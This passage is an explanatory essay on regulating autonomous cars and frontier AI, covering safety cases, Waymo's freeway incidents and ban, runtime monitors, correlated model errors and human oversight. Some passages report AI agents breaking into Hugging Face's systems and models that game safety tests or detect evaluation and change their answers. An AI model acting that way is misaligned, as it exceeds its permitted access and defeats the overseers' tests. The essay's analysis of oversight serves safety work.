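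UL 4600 therefore also calls for indicators that are monitored once the cars are in service. For each one, the company attaches a measurement and a limit to a claim in its safety case. For example, a limit of zero entries into closed freeway construction zones would have given Waymo a reason to re-examine its safety argument after the Phoenix incidents, before the Bay Area ones.

An indicator helps only if somebody acts on it. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, yet the Nimrod safety case, finished four months later, still did not deal with the danger. Indicators are also much less useful against a fleet-wide disaster, because there may be no warning before it happens.

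### Safety cases for frontier AI

OpenAI proposed something similar for its most capable models after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case as an ideal to work towards because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

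OpenAI's guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor a model. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use monitors that can pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover later use of the model, inside or outside the company.

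In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi reports that staff would also record dissents and imagine in advance how the run could go wrong, and that the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would have to approve it. He thinks the full list would be a large improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is probably right, because a list of safeguards becomes a safety case only when somebody does the hardest part, which is to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

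OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The reviewers named there are OpenAI's own safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, whereas QinetiQ was a separate company.

Developers can write a sound safety case for a weak model, because testers can show that it fails at the steps needed to cause harm. Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet do the same for a model capable enough to be dangerous. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that such a model is safe. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on a test may only mean that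 training taught the model to game the test.

Even the first step of a safety case is difficult. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers draw a boundary around the system and usually argue that it is safe in specified conditions when people use it as intended. A robotaxi company can limit its claim to certain streets, but an AI agent that can break into other computers may change its operating conditions. For example, an engineer who drew the boundary around OpenAI's test environment would have excluded Hugging Face.

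If nobody can write a convincing safety case, a strict regulator should refuse permission. Westover expects that commercial pressure would instead lead auditors to accept weak arguments, and companies would continue as before with the auditors' approval. The Nimrod gives this prediction some support. Westover adds that approving models one at a time ignores other dangers, such as theft of the method for building one. He would restrict AI research now, while better ways of assessing risk are developed. A regulator could do that and still demand safety cases, so his argument is mainly a reason not to rely on them alone.

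### What a regulator needs in order to refuse

A regulator first needs the legal power to refuse approval, with the burden of proof on the developer. A missed deadline should also count as a refusal, or a company could win approval by submitting more documents than the regulator can read. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but they left enforcement open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further on 30 November with proposals that would let the government block unsafe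 models and place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

A regulator also needs enough people to check the safety case. Suppose a robotaxi safety case has 400 claims that rest directly on evidence, and an expert takes two days to check each one. The first check would take 800 working days, or nearly four people for a year. If the company updates its software every month and each update affects a tenth of the claims, rechecking them would take another 960 days a year. One company would occupy about eight specialists in its first year, before they ran any tests of their own. These figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a regulator with two or three experts for a whole industry would mostly have to trust what it read.

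The specialists who review a safety case would need to include safety engineers, statisticians, machine learning experts and people who know the setting, such as road crews. They need raw driving logs, because a summary contains only what the developer chose to include. They should be able to run their own scenarios in the developer's simulator and speak privately to engineers who disagreed with the safety case's conclusion. For a frontier model, they also need the training records and earlier versions of the model, because a reviewer who sees only the finished model's answers may be unable to tell a safe model from one that has detected the test and changed its answers.

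## Limits on where and how widely a system may operate

A regulator can approve a system only for the conditions where its safety case is convincing. It can allow a robotaxi on city streets, for example, and ask for more evidence about freeways. It can also limit how many copies of the system operate.

### Permission in stages

California permits self-driving cars in three stages. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to run a commercial service. During the first stage, a person can take over when the software fails, so engineers can find common faults with little harm to anyone. Few companies get through all three stages. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies that could test with a driver and six that could test without one. Three had received permits for driverless commercial service, though Cruise had since lost its permit.

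Each permit covers a stated operating domain. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must identify where and when its cars will operate and which conditions they can't handle, such as bad weather. It must also certify that the cars are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside that domain. It needs new approval to add a type of road, enter a new area, remove a weather limit or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. *Waymo Issued California's First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads* (Stumpf, 2018) describes an early permit that let Waymo test around Palo Alto by day or night at up to 65 mph, but in nothing worse than fog and light rain.

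For passenger cars, a change of this kind now requires at least 25,000 more test miles. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing over that distance, so the company will probably find such faults with passengers on board.

Limits are easiest to enforce when a map shows where they apply. A company can keep its cars off freeways by removing freeways from their routes. Floods are harder to handle because they can appear in new places. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads, its temporary remedy was to tighten their weather limits and update their maps, according to NHTSA. Road works are harder still, because an order to stay out of closed lanes would rely on the same software that had already failed to keep cars out of them. A regulator that wants to protect road crews reliably therefore has to impose a broader ban.

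Better communication with the cars might allow a smaller ban. California's new rules let local emergency officials send companies an electronic order to keep their cars out of an area, and a company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. Road crews could use a similar message to alert the cars to a closure before they reached it. The cars would still need to recognise the cones whenever a crew forgot to send the message.

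### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, who called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". A Waymo manager noted that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways; both kinds of activity later caused problems.

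The first reported incursions into road works by Waymo cars were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo's filing, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), explains that its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. Despite these improvements, seven cars entered a closed lane in the Bay Area on 18 May, and the committee met again the next day. Waymo paused its freeway service, recalled 3,871 driving systems in June, updated the software and returned to freeways in July.

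The second repair failed too. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press (2026). A day later another Waymo, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. These incidents were probably not isolated. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that a later Waymo filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

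On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California's freeways, either with passengers or for testing. It cited an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered areas where crews were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority there. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

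The rules California adopted on 28 April allow this kind of targeted ban. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types or operating hours, or require a person in the car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the fault.

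A targeted restriction is easier to impose than a complete shutdown. An agency that can only close a whole service may wait for stronger evidence, perhaps until someone is hurt. The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. Waymo's November recall over closed lanes covers its entire driverless fleet, so the DMV could apparently stop every Waymo car in the state until the company has a remedy. That would prevent many safe trips on city streets to deal with a fault on freeways.

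### Whether the freeway ban makes people safer

The DMV acted after two repairs had failed and before anybody died. But its ban also moved people onto other roads or into other cars, which have their own risks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways could change the routes, length and cost of trips. Some passengers will presumably switch to human drivers.

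A rough estimate of the harm from this limit requires several guesses. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. Suppose a fifth of them used a freeway for ten miles each, which comes to 52 million miles a year. Waymo's record on city streets implies about 1.1 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers. Suppose human drivers have half as many of these crashes per mile on freeways as on city streets, and Waymo's cars would have 95% fewer than human drivers on freeways if they could handle road works.

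| How people make these trips | Serious-injury crashes a year |
|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways, leaving out road works | 0.3 |
| Waymo on city streets | 0.6 |
| Human drivers on freeways | 5.6 |

Keeping Waymo off all freeways for a year would then cause about 0.3 extra serious crashes if every passenger kept using Waymo, and about 5.3 if they all switched to human drivers.

The suspension's benefit depends on how often an incursion would end in a serious crash. Eleven incidents in 40 days is a rate of about 100 a year. If every passenger stayed with Waymo, the suspension would prevent more serious crashes than it caused as long as more than one in 340 incursions would have ended in a serious crash. If every passenger switched to human drivers, the threshold would be one in 19. Waymo's cars had 24 reported incursions in April, May and the autumn without a crash. With 95% confidence, that rules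 out only a crash probability above about 12% per incursion, so the record doesn't show whether the suspension would prevent more serious crashes than it caused.

The ban still seems right, at least temporarily. Cars that drive at speed into areas where people work on foot could easily hit someone more than once in every 340 such incidents, and one crash could injure several workers. The workers also didn't choose to take the ride, and a death among them could set off the backlash Kalra feared. The case for the ban weakens the longer it lasts, especially if most passengers switch to human drivers.

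A narrower restriction might have been less disruptive. For example, the DMV could have allowed freeway trips only during hours when crews rarely close lanes. That would probably have prevented some incursions, but police can hold back traffic at any time of day.

Deciding when to lift the ban will be difficult too. At the million freeway miles a week guessed above, eleven incidents in 40 days is about one per 520,000 miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a new repair had made incidents ten times rarer would take nearly 16 million freeway miles without an incursion. A hundred test cars, each driving 500 miles a day, would need about ten months.

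Waymo can get useful evidence faster by deliberately sending test cars with safety drivers past closures. If the cars handled 300 varied closures correctly, that would show with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than 1% of closures like those. The DMV should ask how Waymo chose the closures, because 300 closures neatly marked with cones would provide little evidence of how the cars handle a badly marked one.

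### How growth reveals faults and multiplies them

A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles appears about every two years in a fleet that drives 5 million miles a year, and about every two and a half weeks in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The fault appears much sooner in the larger fleet, but it also recurs more often while engineers work on a repair. If the repair takes three months, the small fleet can expect about 0.1 further incidents before it is finished, and the large fleet about five.

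Total harm can therefore rise while the system gets safer. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, although the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. A regulator who looked only at the total would conclude that the cars were getting worse, but the rate alone might lead them to overlook that a fault of any given frequency now affects more people.

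Being able to stop a large fleet quickly can offset the added risk from its size. If the company with the large fleet could ground it, or keep it away from the conditions that trigger the fault, within a day of the first incident, it could expect only about 0.06 further incidents, fewer than the small fleet would have during a three-month repair. This works only if the company recognises the first incident as a sign of the fault, and if incidents come one at a time.

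A cap on the number of self-driving cars in a fleet would limit the damage when they fail, but it would also lead to more serious crashes if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Halving a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would move about 104 million miles a year to human drivers, if people made all the same trips. On Waymo's own figures for city streets, that would cause about 21 more serious-injury crashes a year.

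Halving the fleet would halve the harm from a fleet-wide failure, if that harm is proportional to the number of cars. The cap would avoid a net increase in serious crashes only if such failures would otherwise cause at least 42 a year on average. A failure expected once in 50 years would have to cause 2,100 serious crashes at once, or nearly one for every two cars in Waymo's present fleet of 4,488. A permanent cap on robotaxis looks hard to justify on these grounds.

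A temporary cap gives up much less of the system's benefit than a long-term one. For instance, when a company enters a new type of road, the regulator could let it double its fleet there only after its cars have driven a set distance without a severe failure. Fewer cars would then pass road works during the company's first months on freeways. A long-term cap makes more sense if harm grows faster than the fleet does. Fifty stalled cars may only delay traffic, while 5,000 could block every route to a hospital.

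### One cause, many failures

Waymo's cars in San Francisco had a common-cause failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that a car should go, and so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting in the road made the congestion worse, and Waymo suspended its service.

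An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Twenty remote workers who each answer two requests a minute can handle 40 a minute. A thousand cars that each send one request an hour produce only about 17 a minute. If a power cut makes each car send a request every ten minutes, 100 arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 60 a minute. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem, because one car does not overload the workers.

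Sharing a system can do harm even when nothing breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that choose between job applicants using either their own judgement or a slightly more accurate algorithm that their rivals can also use. Any single firm may do better with the algorithm. But when every firm uses it, they all make the same mistakes, so an applicant whom it wrongly ranks low is ranked low everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the firms can end up with worse employees overall than if they had all relied on their own judgement. This is a theoretical result, and a sufficiently accurate shared algorithm would still leave everyone better off.

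Using models from different companies may not make their errors very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

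### Staggered updates and several suppliers

Staggered updates are an easy way to stop a new fault from reaching every copy at once. Suppose a company whose fleet drives 4 million miles a week installs an update in 1% of its cars for a week, then in 10% for another week, and then in the rest. If the update contains a fault that causes an incident every 100,000 miles, the company can expect about four incidents in those two weeks, with a 99% chance of at least one before the full release. If it had updated every car immediately, it could have expected 40 in the first week.

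Staggering is much less effective against rare faults. A fault that occurs once every 10 million miles would have only about a 4% chance of appearing during the two weeks. Staggering also doesn't protect against a power cut, or a fault that lies dormant in every car until a certain date.

Delaying an update can cause harm when the update is a repair. If the old software causes an incident every 100,000 miles and the new version fixes the fault, the two-week schedule allows about 76 incidents that an immediate release would have prevented. A regulator should therefore let companies release urgent repairs faster. But releasing an update too quickly can also be dangerous. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but not this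 type of update, which it sent out quickly to counter new threats. A short trial on a few computers would very probably have revealed the fault, since it crashed machines almost immediately.

Regulators could also require several suppliers, for example by allowing no company more than half of a city's robotaxi trips. Suppose each company has a 1% chance each year of a failure that stops its whole fleet. With one supplier, the city has a 1% chance of losing the entire service. With two equal suppliers whose failures are independent, it has about a 2% chance of losing half the service and a 0.01% chance of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, so having two suppliers helps only if losing the whole service is more than twice as bad as losing half.

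The second supplier may also be less safe. If it had 5 serious crashes per 100 million miles and the leader had 1.1, giving the second supplier half of a fleet's 208 million annual miles would cause about four more serious crashes a year. If only one company were approved, the rule would halve the number of cars running until another qualified. Rival companies may depend on the same mobile network, chips or traffic lights, so their failures would be less independent than the calculation assumes.

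Requiring variety therefore makes the most sense where a complete loss of service would be a disaster, as with the software that controls a power grid or dispatches ambulances. A city can more easily go a day without robotaxis, as long as the stalled cars don't block its streets.

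## Backup systems and human supervisors

Some faults will get past tests, safety cases and staggered updates. A developer can prepare for them by having a simpler machine or a person take over when the learned system goes wrong. A machine does this well when the danger is easy to measure and stopping is safe. People do it much less reliably than lawmakers seem to assume when they require human supervision.

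### A simple controller behind a capable one

Engineers call the standard design for a machine backup *Simplex*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a small rover with a neural network in control. The design works like this:

1. The learned controller drives, because it performs best.
2. A *runtime monitor*, a separate component, keeps checking measurements such as the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
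3. If a measurement crosses a set limit, the monitor disconnects the learned controller.
4. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, brings the machine to a safe state, usually a stop.
5. The monitor hands control back when conditions are safe again.

With this design, the safety proof has to cover only the monitor and the backup, not the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't need the network's abilities. For example, a program that can only brake is far easier to verify than one that can drive through a city.

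The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. Nesti and colleagues also tested the design on a pole balanced on a motorised arm. Once the pole leans too far, the simple backup controller can't bring it upright, so the monitor must switch before then. A weaker backup requires an earlier switch, which leaves the learned controller less freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to loosen this limit by choosing between several backups as conditions change.

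### Recognising danger in time

Some dangers are easy for a monitor to recognise. A monitor that braked for any large object in the lidar readings would probably have stopped the Cruise car from hitting the articulated bus. A closed freeway lane is much harder to recognise, because the lane may be empty and every measurement may be normal until the car reaches a worker. The monitor would have to recognise cones and signs itself.

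A monitor could instead check whether the network's input is unlike its training data. But Valentin notes that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar scores. A strict threshold then causes many false alarms, and a loose one misses real dangers.

Even a good monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones, because real dangers are rare. Suppose a car's learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles. A monitor that catches every mistake but also raises a false alarm once every 1,000 miles will stop the car needlessly 100 times for each useful stop. Needless stops can cause rear-end crashes, so engineers have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

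The monitor must also detect danger farther ahead at higher speeds. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds and the car then brakes hard, the car takes about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and 66 metres, six times as far, from a freeway speed of 65 mph.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Railways have an obvious safe state. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red.

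Stopping is usually safe for a car too, but a stopped car can block traffic, as happened during San Francisco's power cut, and one that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. A good backup therefore has to be able to pull the car over, which is harder than braking.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can sometimes fly without one of its functions. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that help the aircraft fly slowly. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew landed without it. But if a neural network flew the whole aircraft, its backup would have to fly it to a runway, perhaps hours away, and land it.

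A backup could still make the safety claim much easier to test. Suppose the network gets the aircraft into serious trouble once in 1,000 flight hours. To meet the limit of one catastrophe per billion hours, the monitor and backup together could fail in at most one in a million such emergencies. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million successful trials, compared with three billion hours for the network alone. But the trials would have to resemble the emergencies that actually happen.

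### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a safeguard has two channels, such as two braking computers, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. If 1% of each channel's failures also disable the other, these shared failures alone occur once in a million demands, about 100 times as often.

| Number of channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 1% of failures are shared by every channel |
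|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in a million |
| Three | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

When most joint failures have a shared cause, adding a third channel barely improves reliability. Cutting the proportion of failures that are shared from 1% to 0.1% helps much more, making joint failures of two channels about nine times rarer.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more.

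Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers had checked for only one of the two angles.

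Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program and that using several versions might still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The 48 accepted versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, taking a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

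That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one very bad version caused more than half of the single-version failures. Without that version, the single-version average would have been about 173. Voting helps when one version has a fault, but it does little when most versions share the same mistake. Many of the agents used the wrong circle in one geometric test, regardless of the programming language they were writing in.

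AI models share errors on other tasks too, so using one model to check another is riskier than it seems. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer. When they had models grade each other, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked an answer correct when they would have made the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

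Choosing models that work differently reduces the risk that a system and its backup fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by compressing their written answers together. The number of shared wrong answers in excess of chance was about half as high for the most different pairs as for the most similar. For physical machines, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends a backup that uses different algorithms or sensors. For a camera-based driving system, a lidar-based brake is a better safeguard than a second camera network, even if the second network is more accurate.

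A person might be the most independent check available on an AI system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But a supervisor who sees only the machine's camera feed and its suggested answer loses much of that independence.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

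Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

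Article 14 requires more than having somebody present, but it doesn't specify what share of errors a supervisor should catch or how much time they need to respond. A company could provide a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and still have a supervisor who misses most failures.

Experiments give good reason to expect human supervisors to miss rare failures. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made an unusually long jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

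A good learned system fails far less often than that. At the guessed rate of one incursion per 520,000 freeway miles, a supervisor who spent 2,000 hours a year in a Waymo car at 60 mph would see one about every four years.

Human supervisors can fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. In a 2018 test-track study, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a car that steered itself very reliably for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it. Many had apparently come to trust the car to avoid it.

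Experts also defer to machines. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over. A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their hospitals began using AI in others. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the decline.

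### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crossing. When it identified an emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because false alarms were common.

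Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with such emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. The company had also switched off the car's original automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, to stop the two from conflicting. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its braking system would have avoided 17 of them.

The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. If a regulator punished only the driver, other companies could still give someone the same monotonous job.

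### The school bus in Austin

A remote worker can be fully attentive and still make a machine less safe. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo told regulators about a recall over the same kind of mistake. An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out while it picked up children.

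The car then asked a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, which could be a poor picture, haste or a simple misreading.

The car had been waiting safely until the worker's answer let it move. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) had warned in *Assured Autonomy* that coordination between a system and its operator can create new failures. In this case, a better default would probably have prevented the mistake. Wrongly answering "no" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed the car by a minute. The software could require stronger evidence before moving than before waiting, for example by ignoring a "no" while the car's cameras detect flashing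 red lights.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The claim may be true, but it doesn't show that the remote workers make the cars safer.

### When supervision helps

Human supervisors may worsen the results of AI systems that usually outperform them. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

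A supervisor can add errors by overruling correct answers. Suppose a diagnostic system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. A doctor catches half of those errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct answers. Fifty errors remain and the doctor adds 198, so the total rises from 100 to 248. Supervision still reduces harm if the errors the doctor catches are, on average, at least four times as harmful as those the doctor adds, so a supervisor who prevents a few disasters may be worth having even if the total number of errors rises.

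Breast-cancer screening shows that a well-designed division of work can help. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted one group's mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. This approach detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers without AI, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The radiologists had time to think, and the software directed their attention to the images most likely to contain cancer. But the trial didn't test the software alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

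Remote workers can help robotaxis in the same way, with decisions that can wait. They are far too slow to prevent a crash, because a worker might need five seconds to read and answer a question, and a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in that time. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked by itself. The NTSB reports that a remote worker then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

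### What a rule should specify

A useful oversight rule would begin with the failures that the supervisor is supposed to catch. For each one, it should specify:

- how much time the supervisor will have, and how much people need in realistic trials;
- what the supervisor can see besides the system's own conclusion;
- what the system does if the supervisor is slow, silent or wrong;
- how many machines one person may supervise, including during a power cut or storm;
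- how often the supervisor must do the job without the machine, to stay in practice.

The rule should also require the company to measure how well supervision works, for example by planting errors among real cases without telling supervisors which they are. Airports do this when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. If supervisors catch 59 planted errors in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors like those. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which should help supervisors stay alert.

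Companies can safely test supervisors by planting errors in recorded driving or old medical scans, but doing this safely in a moving car is harder. The planted errors may also be too easy to catch. Even so, measured results from realistic tests are much better evidence that supervisors catch failures than their job title is. If a company can't show that its supervisors catch a particular failure, its safety case shouldn't count them as protection against it.

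## Incident reports, recalls and software updates

Some faults will reach the public whatever a regulator does beforehand, so regulators also rely on reports and repairs. Somebody reports an incident, investigators trace it to a defect, the company corrects the defect, and someone checks that the correction worked. This process has probably made cars and airliners much safer. It works less well when failures are rare or hurt nobody, because people then have little to report and little to test a repair against.

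### A fault that the reporting rules missed

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, which the agency learned of from the media, and no public complaints or reports from Waymo. The agency thought there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

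Waymo had no duty to report the incident under NHTSA's standing order on automated driving, because the car hit nothing. The order, which dates from 2021, covers only crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains the current version. A company must report a crash within five days if its self-driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash:

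- killed someone or sent someone to hospital;
- set off an airbag;
- involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- left a vehicle needing a tow.

The company must report lesser crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if its car hit another vehicle. An unverified allegation of a crash is enough to start the reporting period.

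NHTSA loosened the order in 2025 by dropping a one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes and the requirement to report many minor ones. In May 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It refused requests to add near misses and total mileage, arguing that reporting them would burden companies and that it can ask for more detail when it investigates. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, criticizes the revised order for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting.

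NHTSA's argument makes sense for minor bumps, but the agency can only ask for more detail about a problem it has already heard of. Driving past a school bus's stop arm is a much stronger sign that a car might kill a child than scraping a wall is. NHTSA could add a short list of dangerous violations to the order, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane. Software could find many of these violations with little effort in the data that self-driving cars record. It would miss cases in which the car never recognised the bus, so the agency would still need reports from outsiders.

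Other reporting laws treat harmless failures differently:

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Dangerous failures that hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Crashes | Five days if severe, otherwise the next month | Left out |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Mostly left out |
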